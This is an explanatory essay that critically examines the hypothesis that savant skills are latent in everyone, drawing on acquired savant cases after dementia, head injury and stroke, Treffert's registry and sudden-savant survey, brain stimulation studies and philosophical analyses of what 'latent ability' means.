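# Acquired savant abilities after brain injury and the latent-capacity hypothesis

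## Savant skills and the claim that everyone has them

Savant syndrome is a rare condition in which a person with a developmental disability, brain injury or brain disease has a skill in a narrow field that far exceeds their other abilities. The skill usually appears in early childhood. Occasionally it first appears later in life, after a head injury, a stroke or the onset of dementia, and psychiatrists call such a person an acquired savant. *Enhanced artistic creativity with temporal lobe degeneration* (Miller et al., 1996) describes one, a successful businessman with no previous interest in art. He began painting at 56, at the onset of a dementia that later left him unable to recognise the meaning of many words, and won awards at local art shows between the ages of 63 and 66.

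It is not obvious how losing nerve cells could give someone the ability to paint, so some researchers infer that the ability was there before the damage and that the healthy brain had suppressed it. Several of them suppose that the same is true of everybody. This view, the latent-capacity hypothesis, holds that savant skills exist unexpressed in ordinary brains and that damage or stimulation releases them.

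### What counts as a savant

Most savant skills fall into five fields: music, art, calendar calculation, mathematics, and mechanical or spatial skill (Treffert, 2013, *Savant Syndrome*). Calendar calculation means naming the day of the week for any date. The mathematical skill is often very fast mental arithmetic, and spatial skill includes judging distances precisely by eye or taking apart and reassembling a complicated machine. Nearly all of these skills come with a deep but narrow memory for the material of the field.

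Darold Treffert, a Wisconsin psychiatrist who met his first savant in 1962 and studied the condition until his death in 2020, graded savant skills on a scale he admitted was subjective. The lowest grade is "splinter skills", such as memorising number plates or bus timetables. Talented savants are conspicuously good at music, art or another skill, even compared with their peers. Prodigious savants, who are extremely rare, would count as geniuses if they had no disability. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* gives the autistic artist Stephen Wiltshire, who draws minutely detailed cityscapes from memory, as an example of a prodigious savant.

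The upper two grades also depend on how the skill compares with other people's abilities, but the basic definition depends only on how it compares with the person's other abilities. This matters in acquired cases because a middling ability to draw will stand out more and more as dementia destroys someone's language and judgement, even if the drawing never improves.

Treffert also sorted savants by how their skill arises. In congenital savants, it appears in childhood alongside a developmental disability, most often autism. The usual estimate that one autistic person in ten has some savant skill comes from a 1978 questionnaire, in which parents reported such abilities in 531 of 5,400 autistic children. In acquired savants, the skill follows a brain injury or disease in a person who had developed normally. Late in his career, Treffert added a third kind, the sudden savant, who has neither a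 disability nor an injury. He conceded that "sudden genius" would be a better name, because savant syndrome by definition includes an underlying disability.

Most of the numbers in this field come from Treffert's registry. Treffert and Rebedew (2015) counted 319 savants in it, 287 congenital and 32 acquired. By 2018 Treffert had records of 91 acquired cases. That is a small number for more than thirty years of collecting cases worldwide, given how common head injuries and strokes are, though nobody searched for cases systematically.

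The registry began in 1984 as a folder. It held letters and later e-mails from visitors to a website, along with press stories and Treffert's personal contacts. In 2012 a medical student, David Rebedew, organised the material. He and Treffert started with 367 people and removed 44 who had no disability and four whose only ability was synaesthesia (a blending of the senses), precocious reading or high intelligence. Treffert and Rebedew acknowledge that the reports are "not formally corroborated" and that the registry cannot show how common the condition is. Extrasensory perception is one of the registry's skill categories and accounts for 1% of the congenital savants' principal skills.

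The way cases reached the registry probably also affected its mix of skills. Among its congenital savants, the principal skill is music for 25% and calendar calculation for 5%. A Finnish survey of institutions in 2000 found 45 savants among 31,300 patients, and 62% of those savants could calculate calendar dates while 7% had a musical skill. Some of the difference arises because the registry figures count only principal skills and the survey counted all skills. But a child who plays the piano brilliantly is also much more likely to be described in a newspaper or in a letter to a psychiatrist than a resident of an institution who can calculate calendar dates.

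Hoffmann, King and Ross (2026), in *Traumatic brain injury and neurological stealth syndromes*, listed nine of the 73 head-injury patients at a cognitive neurology clinic (12 per cent) as having "hyperfunction or superlative abilities". Doctors had referred these patients for cognitive or behavioural trouble, so the figure is a poor guide to head injuries in general. The category is also broader than savant skills, since the nine include one stand-up comedian, one person who made music and language "renditions" with the help of AI, and one clairvoyant.

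### The eleven sudden savants

Sudden savant cases matter to the hypothesis because they seem to occur without brain damage. If a skill can appear suddenly in a healthy person, the case that it was there all along looks stronger. Almost all the evidence for these cases comes from one survey, *The Sudden Savant*, which Treffert and Ries published in 2021.

The participants were already somewhat familiar with savant syndrome and had themselves written to the Treffert Center to describe what had happened to them and ask about it. The Center sent 13 of them a 34-question online questionnaire, and eight completed it. In July 2018, while the study was under way, Treffert published *Brain Gain*, a Scientific American blog post that listed the signs of the condition: an abrupt start, no earlier interest, an immediate grasp of rules the person had never studied, and a compulsion to use the skill.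 Three more people joined the study after the post appeared, bringing the total to 11, and they may well have read the description before answering questions about whether they fitted it.

Nine of the 11 reported a skill in art, three in music and two in mathematics, with some overlap. The average age at onset was about 45. Ten said the skill had grown since it first appeared, and four were spending eight hours a day on it.

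Their answers fit the definition poorly. The definition rules out prior interest, yet three people had been interested in the skill before, and one of them described it as a main hobby. Six named a circumstance that might have played a part, although the definition also rules out any apparent cause. These circumstances included sepsis, a head injury 14 years earlier and early-onset dementia. Someone whose skill appeared with early-onset dementia would ordinarily count as an acquired savant. The onset was not always sudden either. Three people said the compulsion developed over one to three months, and one said it took more than a year.

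A questionnaire like this cannot show how skilled anyone was. Treffert and Ries describe no tests of drawing, playing or calculating, no blind judging of the work and no brain scans. The questionnaire also cannot show that the ability was new, because a person who has never seriously tried to draw does not know how well they would have done. K. A., a 28-year-old lawyer who suddenly found in a shopping mall that he understood scales and chords, could already play simple popular songs and had presumably been hearing harmony all his life. There was also no comparison group of adults who took up painting in their forties, became absorbed in it and improved quickly. The 11 people had written in themselves, and without such a group it is hard to say what else is unusual about them.

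Treffert and Ries also tell the story of M. H., though they left him out of the 11. He recalled speaking perfect German for 15 or 20 minutes one evening in a West German bistro in the 1980s, then losing the ability. He had been in the country for 25 months and had learned only a few phrases. His account may be true, but his own memory is the only evidence of how good his German was.

### The brain regions, the dementia and the stimulation methods

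The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has left and right hemispheres connected by a thick bundle of fibres. In most people, language depends more on the left hemisphere, and many spatial tasks depend more on the right. Each hemisphere has a frontal lobe behind the forehead and a temporal lobe at the side, above the ear. The visual cortex, which handles signals from the eyes, is at the back.

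The frontal lobes support planning, judgement and social restraint, partly by damping activity elsewhere in the brain. Scientific American's *A Rare Form of Dementia Can Unleash Creativity* gives the example of a person who thinks of a rude remark but does not make it. The anterior (front) temporal lobes are important for meaning. People with damage to the left one lose the names and categories of things but can often still recall what the things look like.

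Frontotemporal dementia (FTD) is a group of diseases that destroy the frontal and temporal lobes. It affects about 60,000 Americans, according to UCSF (2023), the San Francisco university where Miller works, and typically begins in a person's fifties or sixties, earlier than most dementias. The first signs of the behavioural variant are changes of character, such as apathy, tactlessness or a loss of empathy. In the semantic variant, damage to the anterior temporal lobes erodes knowledge of what words and objects mean. In the nonfluent variant, speech becomes halting and effortful. Other variants overlap with movement disorders. Miller's reports from the 1990s use the older label "temporal variant" for patients with failing anterior temporal lobes and relatively healthy frontal lobes. Most of these patients would probably be diagnosed with the semantic variant today.

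"Disinhibition" has two meanings here. Doctors call patients disinhibited when they shoplift or insult strangers, as the businessman did. In the theory of acquired savants, disinhibition means that one brain region becomes more active after the loss of another that had suppressed it. A patient's disinhibited behavior does not by itself show that this change has occurred in the brain.

Two techniques let researchers briefly alter brain activity in healthy volunteers. In repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation (rTMS), a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses through the skull to induce small electric currents in the cortex below. At low frequencies, around one pulse a second, researchers use it to reduce activity in that patch of cortex for some minutes, an effect called a "virtual lesion". Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) is gentler and less precise. It passes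 a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. The current can't make nerve cells fire by itself, but it is meant to make the cortex more excitable under one electrode and less excitable under the other.

Both methods need a placebo, because people often do better the second time they try a task, and better still if they expect to. The placebo is sham stimulation, in which the volunteer sits through the same session with the same equipment but gets no effective stimulation. Convincing sham rTMS is difficult because a real coil clicks loudly and taps the scalp.

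### How the hypothesis arose

Allan Snyder, a vision researcher at the University of Sydney, and his colleague John Mitchell proposed in 1999 that everyone has savant skills. They were thinking about autistic savants rather than people with brain injuries. They argued that every brain works out a great deal of detail about what it sees and hears, then discards the detail from consciousness once it has recognised the object. On this view, savants can still get at the detail, an ability Snyder calls privileged access. Discover reported that most researchers instead put savants' talents down to compulsive learning.

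Acquired savants later became the main support for the idea that savant skills are latent in everyone. Snyder (2009), in *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, gives several reasons for this view. One is that savants in every culture show the same odd and narrow set of abilities. But "by far, the most compelling argument", he writes, is that the skills can emerge suddenly in people with no history of them. He also accepts that his hypothesis "remains to be proven" and asks for independent replication.

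Most of the well-studied people with no such history came from Miller's clinic. After the 1996 letter, which mentioned three patients who had become painters, Miller and colleagues interviewed 69 people with FTD and found five who had become visual artists early in the disease. In *Emergence of artistic talent in frontotemporal dementia* (1998), they suggested that artistic skill may benefit when the anterior temporal lobes fail, an effect they called "facilitation". The term echoes "paradoxical functional facilitation", which Narinder Kapur coined in 1996 for an improvement in some function caused by brain damage. The left anterior temporal lobe later became the main target of the stimulation experiments, which fits a little awkwardly with the businessman's scan, where blood flow was reduced in both temporal lobes and more so in the right.

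Claims about acquired savant skills became stronger as they were retold. *Functional Correlates of Musical and Visual Ability in Frontotemporal Dementia* (2000) covers 12 patients who had "acquired, or sustained" musical or visual abilities as their dementia progressed, which could include people who kept a talent they already had. In Scientific American's *Accidental Genius*, Treffert describes 12 patients of Miller's who showed such skills for the first time. He then argues that each of us may have an "inner savant".

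Treffert proposed that after damage, often to the left hemisphere, the brain recruits intact tissue elsewhere and forms new connections, which release a dormant capacity. He reasoned that savants know things they never learned, so they must have inherited the knowledge. This "genetic memory" is the weakest part of his theory. Calendar calculation is one of his clearest examples of unlearned knowledge, but the Gregorian calendar dates only from 1582, and some eighteen generations is far too short a time for evolution to have encoded its leap-year rule in the human genome. Savants who can use the calendar must have learned it, even if nobody saw them do so. Snyder's version does not have this problem, because it requires only that people share the same perceptual machinery.

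In 2010, Treffert told Psychiatric News that brain imaging showed the damaged brain "releasing dormant capacities", and added that this raised the question of "the dormant capacities in us all". His first claim, about the patients, means that the businessman already had the ability at 50 but something stopped him from showing it. His second claim is that everyone has dormant capacities.

Even if the patients had a latent ability, it would not follow that everyone has it. Of the 69 people Miller's group interviewed, five became artists, and those five may have had an unusual gift for drawing that they had never had a reason to try. Generalizing from them to everyone requires assuming that they were ordinary in this respect before they fell ill. That assumption is hard to check for a businessman who had no interest in art and left no early drawings. Starting late is also not enough to show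 that the patients' ability was latent. The businessman painted for seven years before he won anything, and his precision increased gradually, which is also consistent with learning.

Experiments on healthy volunteers test more directly whether everyone has latent savant skills. If suppressing activity in part of the temporal cortex for 15 minutes made most people draw like savants, that would support the claim regardless of what the businessman could do at 50.

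## What it means to say an ability was latent

Snyder's claim that savant skills are latent in everyone is the end of a chain of inference that starts with a few patients. He does not number the steps in his 2009 article, and he never states the fourth, though the argument depends on it:

1. The new performance is skilled.
2. The person could not do it before the damage.
3. There was too little time or practice afterwards to learn it.
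4. Damage takes things away and does not add skill.
5. So the ability was already there, and something in the healthy brain held it back.
6. The same ability is there in everyone, and the healthy brain holds it back in everyone.

Premise 5 is itself a conclusion from premises 1 to 4. Premise 6 needs evidence of its own.

Premise 1 would fail if judges who did not know a painter's history rated the pictures no higher than those of healthy adults who had painted for as many hours. Premise 2 would fail if accomplished early drawings turned up, or if a teacher remembered a gifted pupil. The absence of such evidence supports Premise 2 only weakly, because someone who had never tried to paint would have left no evidence of whether they could.

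Premise 3 would be false if a savant's dated works showed the steady improvement of a keen student. Snyder quotes an earlier description of the autistic savant's gift as "apparently not improved by practice", but ten of Treffert's eleven sudden savants said their skill had grown.

Premise 4 is shaky as a general principle. Drilling holes in a plain metal tube only removes metal, yet someone can then play a scale on it, and nothing was suppressing that scale before. Losing part of a brain could likewise leave the rest able to do something new. The premise still has some force because the holes have to be in the right places, while the damage from a stroke or a fall is random. Random damage is very unlikely to build anything as intricate as the ability to play the piano. It could much more easily change how long a person is willing to spend painting, and premise 4 would mislead us if the skill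 developed from a change like that.

Reversal is a natural test of premise 5. If the healthy brain was holding the ability back, the ability should appear at close to full strength when that restraint is lifted and disappear when the restraint returns. Snyder cites reports that acquired savant skills have faded as people recovered from illness. This is the right kind of evidence, but the skills could also have faded because people lost an obsession with painting as they recovered.

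Premise 6 would fail if removing the restraint in a random sample of healthy people left most of them drawing as before. Snyder argues that many things can make a stimulation experiment fail, and that this could partly explain why the skills do not appear in everyone. He may be right, but then a negative result counts against premise 6 only if the researchers can show separately that the stimulation suppressed its target.

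### Four meanings of "latent"

To say that an ability was "already there" can mean at least four things:

- **A blocked skill.** The person has the complete skill, and something stops them from using it.
- **A hidden process.** The brain already does the relevant work, but the person cannot use the result.
- **A readiness to learn.** The person cannot do it yet but would learn unusually fast.
- **An unused ability.** The person has an ordinary ability and has never been interested enough to exercise it.

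The latent-capacity hypothesis can be a bold claim that everyone has a blocked skill or a hidden process of savant quality. It can also mean only that people can learn, or that many have talents they have never used, which hardly anyone doubts. Writers make a mistake when they count evidence for these modest claims as evidence for the bold ones.

A pianist whose hands are tied has a blocked skill. Philosophers would say that she has the general ability to play but lacks the specific ability, which also requires that nothing prevents her from playing at the moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates the difference with a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet or ball. The pianist can play at her usual standard as soon as her hands are untied, and has to stop if they are tied again. If the businessman who began painting at 56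 had a blocked skill at 50, his first pictures should have been about as good as his later ones, but his precision increased gradually.

His case also differs from hers because the supposed restraint was part of him. Philosophers say that something "masks" a disposition when it keeps the disposition from showing without removing it, as an antidote masks arsenic's disposition to poison. They disagree about whether part of a thing can mask that thing's own dispositions, a dispute that Kittle (2015) tries to resolve in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*. Choi argues that if we allow such masks, we must also say that aluminium is disposed to rust, since it has the right microstructure and only its oxide layer protects it, and that a healthy bird is disposed to fall out of the sky, since it has weight and only its ability to fly keeps it up. By the same reasoning, a healthy person whose own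 brain always prevents them from drawing well cannot draw well.

Kittle's solution is to specify the circumstances. The bird has no disposition to fall in ordinary flying conditions, but it probably does in a vacuum or at a height of 10 to 20 kilometres. Similarly, a healthy person might draw like a savant if their left anterior temporal lobe were not working, yet be unable to draw like one as they are. Kittle also allows two opposed dispositions to coexist in the same circumstances if each shows itself only some of the time. For example, a boy may be able to carry a football to the goal line and also be prone to dropping it. This does not help with Snyder's account, in which the healthy brain suppresses the skill in nearly everyone nearly all the time. Snyder's claim is therefore best read as an experimentally testable prediction about what would happen if the suppression stopped.

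Snyder's theory is mainly about a hidden process. One of his examples is absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for reference. He points out that everyone has the necessary "frequency analysers", yet most people cannot name the notes they hear. But such a process is not yet an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action, so speaking French counts and understanding it does not. Naming a note requires knowing which name goes with which sound, as well as registering the note's frequency. Likewise, a visual system may work out the perspective of a street, but drawing the street also requires control of a pencil. Snyder writes that "everyone has the raw information for savant skills", which may well be true, but he also writes that the skills themselves reside in everyone. To support that second claim,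 he needs to show that people can act on the information as soon as they have access to it.

Someone who cannot draw well today but would after a month of lessons is ready to learn. Calling her ability latent is little more informative than saying that a baby has a latent ability to speak French. Many philosophers hold that developing and maintaining a skill takes practice, and on that view she does not yet have a skill that something could block.

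This meaning also fits badly with the rest of the argument. Not everyone can be unusually fast at learning to draw, so the claim about everyone would have to be that people learn faster after the damage than before it. The skill itself would then come from learning, which contradicts premise 3, and the damage would have added something, which goes against the spirit of premise 4.

A person who has an unused ability can exercise it without lessons. According to the conditional analysis, a simple theory of ability, a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. An office worker who would produce a decent watercolour on her first attempt passes this test even if she never buys a brush. The theory has well-known problems. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone who passes the test because he would take a red sweet if he chose to, but whose horror of red sweets makes him unable to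 touch one. Lack of interest is a milder obstacle, but it could also hide a talent for fifty years. A disease that brought on a passion for art would then reveal the talent without releasing it from any suppression.

That is a plausible account of some patients. Snyder cannot mean this when he attributes savant skills to everyone, because he accepts that we fail to draw a realistic scene "unless we are taught tricks".

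Some of the confusion comes from the word "can". In an example from the encyclopedia, whether Jane can ride her bicycle depends on whether we take into account that someone has stolen it. Similarly, whether the businessman could paint at 50 depends on what we hold fixed. Perhaps he could not with the brain and experience he had, but perhaps he could with the same brain and two years of lessons. Both answers can be correct, but only the first bears on whether he had a latent skill.

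A single lucky success is not evidence of latent ability in any of these senses. Anthony Kenny describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and cannot do it again. The player has what Alfred Mele calls a simple ability, as does anyone who has rolled a six, but lacks an intentional ability, which requires some control. Under Romy Jaster's definition, a person has the ability to do something if they succeed in a large enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do it.

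Suppose that 1,000 people throw one dart each, with a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the bull. About ten will hit it, and anyone who hears only from those ten may think them gifted. If the ten throw again, most likely none of them will hit it. Calendar calculation is easy to check by repeated testing, because a guesser names the right weekday one time in seven but gets ten dates right in a row only about once in 280 million tries. A painter who shows visitors the best three of several hundred canvases is much harder to assess.

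### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists make a similar distinction between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky made famous. Competence is roughly what someone can do in favourable conditions, and performance is what they do when other factors interfere. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the extreme example that blocking someone's view does not take away their capacity to read. Researchers also apply the distinction to machines, as *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* describes.

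In animals, researchers can sometimes measure what has been learned separately from how well it is expressed. In *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019) trained mice to lick a tube for water after one tone and to hold back after another. Between trials 1,500 and 2,000, the mice seemed to have learned very little. They licked after 96% of the right tones, but also after 81% of the wrong ones. The researchers then removed the tube for a few dozen trials, so no water was available. The mice still made licking movements after 93% of the right tones, but after only 19% of the wrong ones. They reached expert level after about 1,800 trials when judged without the tube, compared with about 4,700 when judged with it. Rats and ferrets gave similar results on other tasks.

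These animals seem to have had knowledge that they showed only when conditions changed, but they had acquired it in training. In the first 500 trials the mice barely distinguished the tones with or without the tube, so removing it revealed knowledge only after they had learned.

Even a result like this can have another explanation. In *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues (2022) gave 60 people a similar task, in which they had to learn which of twelve unfamiliar figures called for a button press. When the feedback stopped, participants scored higher on a standard measure of discrimination, as the mice had. The researchers fitted several models of learning to the individual choices. In the model that fitted best, people were as sensitive as before to what they had learned, but less inclined to press the button at all. They pressed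 8 percentage points less often for the right figures and 15 points less often for the wrong ones, which was enough to raise the score.

The volunteers had become more cautious, but their access to what they knew had not improved. A brain injury or a magnetic pulse that made someone more careful could improve their drawings in much the same way, without unlocking a skill. So even a real, repeatable improvement after an intervention is not enough to establish premise 5.

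### Skills that come back

The best evidence that a damaged brain can retain a complete skill without using it comes from people who had learned the skill and lost it. Zolpidem, a sleeping pill, has the opposite effect in a few people with severe brain injuries. *Common resting brain dynamics indicate a possible mechanism underlying zolpidem response* (Williams, Conte and colleagues, 2013) describes three of them. One was a 45-year-old man who had fallen from a ladder five years earlier. Without the drug, he made no attempt to speak, and he could hold a comb or a spoon but not show what it was for. Within about an hour of a dose, he spoke fluently, read and wrote simple words, demonstrated how to use both objects and copied patterns with blocks. His score on a standard coma recovery scale was never above 18 without the drug and reached the maximum of 23 after every dose. After taking zolpidem,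 another patient, aged 32, could accurately throw a knuckleball, a baseball pitch that requires an unusual grip, with an arm that shook when he was off the drug.

This response is rare. *A Retrospective Analysis on Clinical Practice-Based Approaches Using Zolpidem and Lorazepam* cites three prospective studies in which 7 of 158 patients overall improved enough to change diagnosis. *Pharmacological treatments in disorders of consciousness*, which covers 32 studies and also counts smaller improvements, puts the proportion at roughly 5 to 20%. The effect does still occur under blinding, at least in people already known to respond. *Changes in cerebral metabolism in patients with a minimally conscious state* describes a randomised comparison with placebo in which all three patients regained functional communication after taking the drug.

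Nearly all the patients in these studies could presumably speak before they were ill or injured, so a treatment that works in only one patient in twenty can still release an ability that patient already had. Likewise, the small number of dementia patients who become artists does not by itself refute the latent-capacity hypothesis.

Lost abilities also return, more briefly, in dementia. In *A Multi-Site Prospective Study of Paradoxical Lucidity in Moderate to Severe Dementia*, Tollock, Leontovich and colleagues (2025) asked the caregivers of 151 patients to log moments of unexpected clarity. The caregivers reported 267 events in 93 patients. Old memories came back in about 35% of the events and practical abilities in about 28%. These are caregivers' impressions, and only about one eligible patient in ten took part, so the true rate could be a good deal lower. In *Early Descriptions of Family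 Caregivers' Experiences With Unexpected Lucidity*, a survey by Kim, Griffin and colleagues (2021), 71% of episodes lasted less than half an hour, which leaves someone with advanced dementia very little time to relearn anything.

Experiments on mice include a control that the human cases lack. A mouse that gets shocks in a particular box at 17 days old will freeze in fear when it returns the next day, but a week later it has forgotten. Power, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, used genetically altered mice in which light could reactivate the brain cells that had been active during the original experience. When the mice were 63 days old, the researchers put them in a different box and switched on the light, and the mice froze. Control mice had been in the first box at the same age without getting shocks. The researchers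 had labelled just as many of their cells in the same region, but the light did not make them freeze. *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* reports a similar recovery in mice that had forgotten another mouse. After light stimulation, they recognised it again two days later.

In these cases there is good reason to believe the ability exists before it returns. The man who fell from the ladder had been talking for most of his life. There is also no serious rival explanation, because a sleeping pill cannot supply knowledge of English and nobody learns a language in an hour.

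With an acquired savant, however, Premise 2 is that the person could not paint before the injury. The more convincingly a case report establishes this, the less direct evidence there is that the ability was already present. Premise 5 then depends on ruling out every other source of the skill, including practice and a talent the person had never used.

Snyder could reply that a hidden process needs no lessons, because everyone has been processing sights and sounds since infancy. That is a fair answer for the perceptual part of drawing or music, but it doesn't explain trained hand skills or calendar calculation, since nobody's senses work out the weekday of a date. To match the evidence from the zolpidem patients, a report of a new artist would need to include a serious attempt at drawing from before the injury, another from the first days after it, and ideally a third from after the effect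 had worn off.

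## Talents reported after head injury, stroke and other sudden damage

Premise 2 should be easier to check after sudden damage than in dementia, because sudden damage happens on a known date. In principle, an investigator can compare what the person could do the day before with what they could do the week after. In the best-known cases, nobody made that comparison, and two of the people had some musical training that later accounts left out.

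Six cases come up repeatedly. Two have been described in research journals. *Seeing mathematics* (Brogaard, Vanni and Silvanto, 2013) reports on Jason Padgett, a furniture salesman who began drawing intricate geometric figures after a beating. *De novo artistic activity following insular–SII ischemia* (Thomas-Anterion, Creac'h and colleagues, 2010) describes a French woman who took up painting after a stroke. For the other four, the main sources are Treffert's article in Scientific American, magazine reporting such as Popular Science's *When Brain Damage Unlocks The Genius Within*, and a book by a neurologist who interviewed one of the four people.

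| Person and skill | Damage | When the skill appeared | Earlier training | Who observed or tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alonzo Clemons, sculpture | Fall at about three, followed by severe intellectual disability | In childhood, after the fall | None known, at an age when little is possible | Treffert, galleries, television crews |
| Orlando Serrell, calendar dates | Baseball to the head at ten, in 1979 | Soon after, once a long headache had ended | None known | Treffert; brain scans at Columbia University |
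| Tony Cicoria, piano | Lightning at 42, in 1994 | Craving for piano music within weeks; playing over years | A few piano lessons as a boy | A neurologist interviewed him; early scans were normal and he declined later tests |
| Jason Padgett, geometric drawing | Beating and concussion, in 2002 | Vision changed soon after, then drawings | School mathematics up to pre-algebra | A research team tested his synaesthesia |
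| Derek Amato, piano | Dive into a shallow pool at 39, in 2006 | Four or five days later | Guitar and drums, but no piano | A friend on the first night; later, brain scans |
| French woman, painting | Stroke at 36 in the left insula | Suddenly, after the stroke | Her doctors call the ability new | Her doctors, who also studied her pain and emotions |

### Two skills that began in childhood

Clemons's skill is hard to doubt. Treffert reports that Clemons can look at a magazine photograph of a horse and model the horse in three dimensions in under half an hour, with every muscle in place. His life-size sculpture of three foals sold for $45,000 in 1987.

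But no three-year-old can model a horse, so premise 2 is only trivially true of Clemons, as it is of every sculptor. It is doubtful whether the fall gave him the skill. A narrow gift that appears in early childhood alongside a disability is the usual congenital pattern, and he might have become a sculptor even if he had been disabled from birth. He also had plenty of time to learn. His mother recalled that clay was his only interest after the accident, and by his late twenties he had filled his apartment with about 500 pieces. This practice could also explain how he learned, without training, to build an armature (the internal frame that holds a sculpture up), which impresses Treffert. Anyone who keeps modelling standing horses in soft clay will find that the legs give way and will look for something to put inside them.

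Serrell can name the weekday of any date since his accident and recall that day's weather. Popular Science says he can do it for "any given date", omitting the restriction to dates since the accident. That restriction matters because a rule for calculating weekdays would work as well for 1950 as for 1990, so someone who can manage only dates since his injury is probably relying at least partly on memory. Treffert writes instead that the Columbia scans confirmed "unconscious calculating". A scan can show which brain regions are more active during a task, but it is hard to see how it could distinguish unconscious arithmetic from well-rehearsed recall.

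Serrell could not have had a latent memory of the weather in March 1985 when the baseball hit him in August 1979. If the blow released anything, it was an unusual ability to remember or an urge to keep track of dates. Nobody had tested him for either at the age of nine. He did not tell his parents about the blow or see a doctor, so the evidence for the injury itself is largely his own account.

### Two pianists who had played before

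Of the six, Amato looks most like a person whose fully formed skill was suddenly released. According to Popular Science, he slept almost continuously for four days, then visited a friend who had a makeshift music studio. He sat down at a cheap keyboard and played for six hours, with rising series of three-note chords in his right hand and a bass line in his left. His friend was in tears. Treffert wrote that Amato had "no special interest or skill in music" and had never touched a piano.

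The part about the piano may well be true. But Amato had learned bar chords on the guitar in high school and played in a garage band, and Reader's Digest's *How Traumatic Brain Injuries Can Unleash Extraordinary Hidden Talents* credits him with "a decent rhythm guitar". A rhythm guitarist already knows which chords sound good after which and has practised keeping time. At a keyboard, he has to learn how to finger the same chords. Doing this fluently on the first evening is still surprising, but much less so than it would be for someone with no musical experience.

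Amato's abilities and limits fit this background. In a studio session for Hidden Brain's *Stroke of Genius* (2016), he improvised music that the programme called beautiful, but he could not read music or play "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". An improviser can stay within the patterns he knows, and listeners have no familiar tune to help them notice mistakes. The Popular Science reporter, who heard him in a hotel bar, did not find him prodigious. Amato said of the reactions to his music, "I wouldn't say any of it's great."

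Treffert diagnosed Amato remotely. The two spoke by phone and video over 15 years, but Treffert never evaluated him in person, according to Fitzgerald's *Studying Acquired Savant Syndrome May Increase Understanding of Creativity*. Andrew Reeves, a Mayo Clinic neurologist, scanned Amato's brain for a television programme and found several white spots, which he acknowledged could have come from earlier concussions. Berit Brogaard, the philosopher and neuroscientist who led the work on Padgett, also examined Amato. She is certain he did not play the piano before the accident. But she told Fitzgerald that nobody can be sure the accident changed his brain without scans from before and immediately after it. She also said she does not know how far he simply became obsessed and had time to cultivate the obsession. In the first weeks he would shut himself in with the piano for two or three days at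 a time.

Rex Jung, a neuroscientist who studies creativity and brain injury, is more critical. He doubts Amato's case because Amato can update his Facebook page and run a marketing campaign, while savants nearly always have some impairment alongside their skill. I don't think this objection is strong, since Amato reported hearing loss, headaches and memory problems, and people can publicise true stories. But the publicity is a reason to want evidence that doesn't come from him.

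Cicoria's story is much closer to ordinary learning. The neurologist Oliver Sacks, who heard it from him directly, tells it in *Excerpt from 'Musicophilia'* (2007). Lightning struck Cicoria, an orthopaedic surgeon, through a pay phone. He had memory trouble for a few weeks, though an MRI scan and an EEG showed nothing wrong. Then, over two or three days, he developed an "insatiable desire to listen to piano music". He ordered sheet music that he could hardly read, and got the use of a piano when a babysitter needed somewhere to store hers. His fingers were stiff, but he taught himself to play, practising from four in the morning until he left for work and again all evening. Later he looked for a teacher.

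Cicoria gave his first public performance about twelve years after the lightning strike, and Sacks writes in *A Bolt from the Blue* that he played with "creditable skill". Even two hours of practice a day would total nearly 9,000 hours over twelve years, so premise 3, that there was too little time to learn, fails here. The craving and the music he began to hear in his head both came suddenly, and the music is the better candidate for a released latent capacity. But his first attempt to write that music down went badly, and nobody can now judge how good the music was.

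Sacks also describes Salimah M., a research chemist who became "addicted" to classical music after surgeons removed a tumour from her right temporal lobe. She had played the piano a little as a girl. Sacks mentions no new skill in her case, which suggests that a passion for music can develop without one.

Retellings of Cicoria's story tend to omit his boyhood music lessons. Iacono and Feltis (2025), in *The intersection of near-death experiences (NDEs) and traumatic brain injury (TBI)*, write that he had "no prior musical training". They also call him a prime example of a TBI survivor, although they define TBI as physical trauma to the head and his scan was normal. They cite no source for another case, a man called Vladimir who began producing precise portraits after a fall, and they label one case in the article "an illustrative composite". Case counts based on reviews like this one may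 include some that never happened as described.

### Padgett and acquired synaesthesia

Padgett never got past pre-algebra at school and told Live Science (*A Beautiful Mind*), "I cheated on everything". Soon after two men beat him outside a karaoke bar, he began to see movement as separate frames and curves as short straight lines joined together. He drew circles built from overlapping triangles, and said this helped him understand pi. A physicist who saw him drawing in a shopping mall urged him to study mathematics, and by 2014 he was in his second year of college.

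The headline's description of Padgett as a "math genius" goes well beyond the evidence. Approximating a circle with many-sided polygons is an insight for someone who had avoided mathematics, but Archimedes used the method to estimate pi more than two thousand years ago. Popular Science reports that Padgett also claims to have discovered a mistake in pi, but no such mistake exists. He needed college courses to understand the equations behind his figures.

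Brogaard and colleagues tested Padgett's synaesthesia. Only some formulas make him see geometric figures. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, showed stronger responses in his left temporal, parietal and frontal lobes to those formulas than to others. Live Science reports that in a further experiment, magnetic pulses to the most active parts of his parietal cortex made the images fade or disappear. These results are good evidence that he really sees the figures, but they don't show how well he draws or reasons compared with other people, or what he could do before 2002. The activity was also confined to the left hemisphere, which doesn't fit well with Treffert's idea that damage on the left usually releases abilities on the right.

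Acquired synaesthesia is easier to establish than an acquired talent. Brogaard (2013), in *Serotonergic Hyperactivity as a Potential Factor in Developmental, Acquired and Drug-Induced Synesthesia*, lists reports of it after strokes, head injuries, seizures, migraine and damage to the optic nerve. Most synaesthetes have had the condition since early childhood, and often have relatives who share it. Their pairings are specific and stable; for example, the number 7 may always look navy blue. The acquired form can be just as automatic, but it is sometimes temporary and sometimes limited to flashes or plain colours. Medical Xpress (2013) described a Toronto stroke patient as the second person known to have acquired synaesthesia from a brain injury, but Brogaard's review cites six papers on strokes and head injuries alone, though some may concern the same patients.

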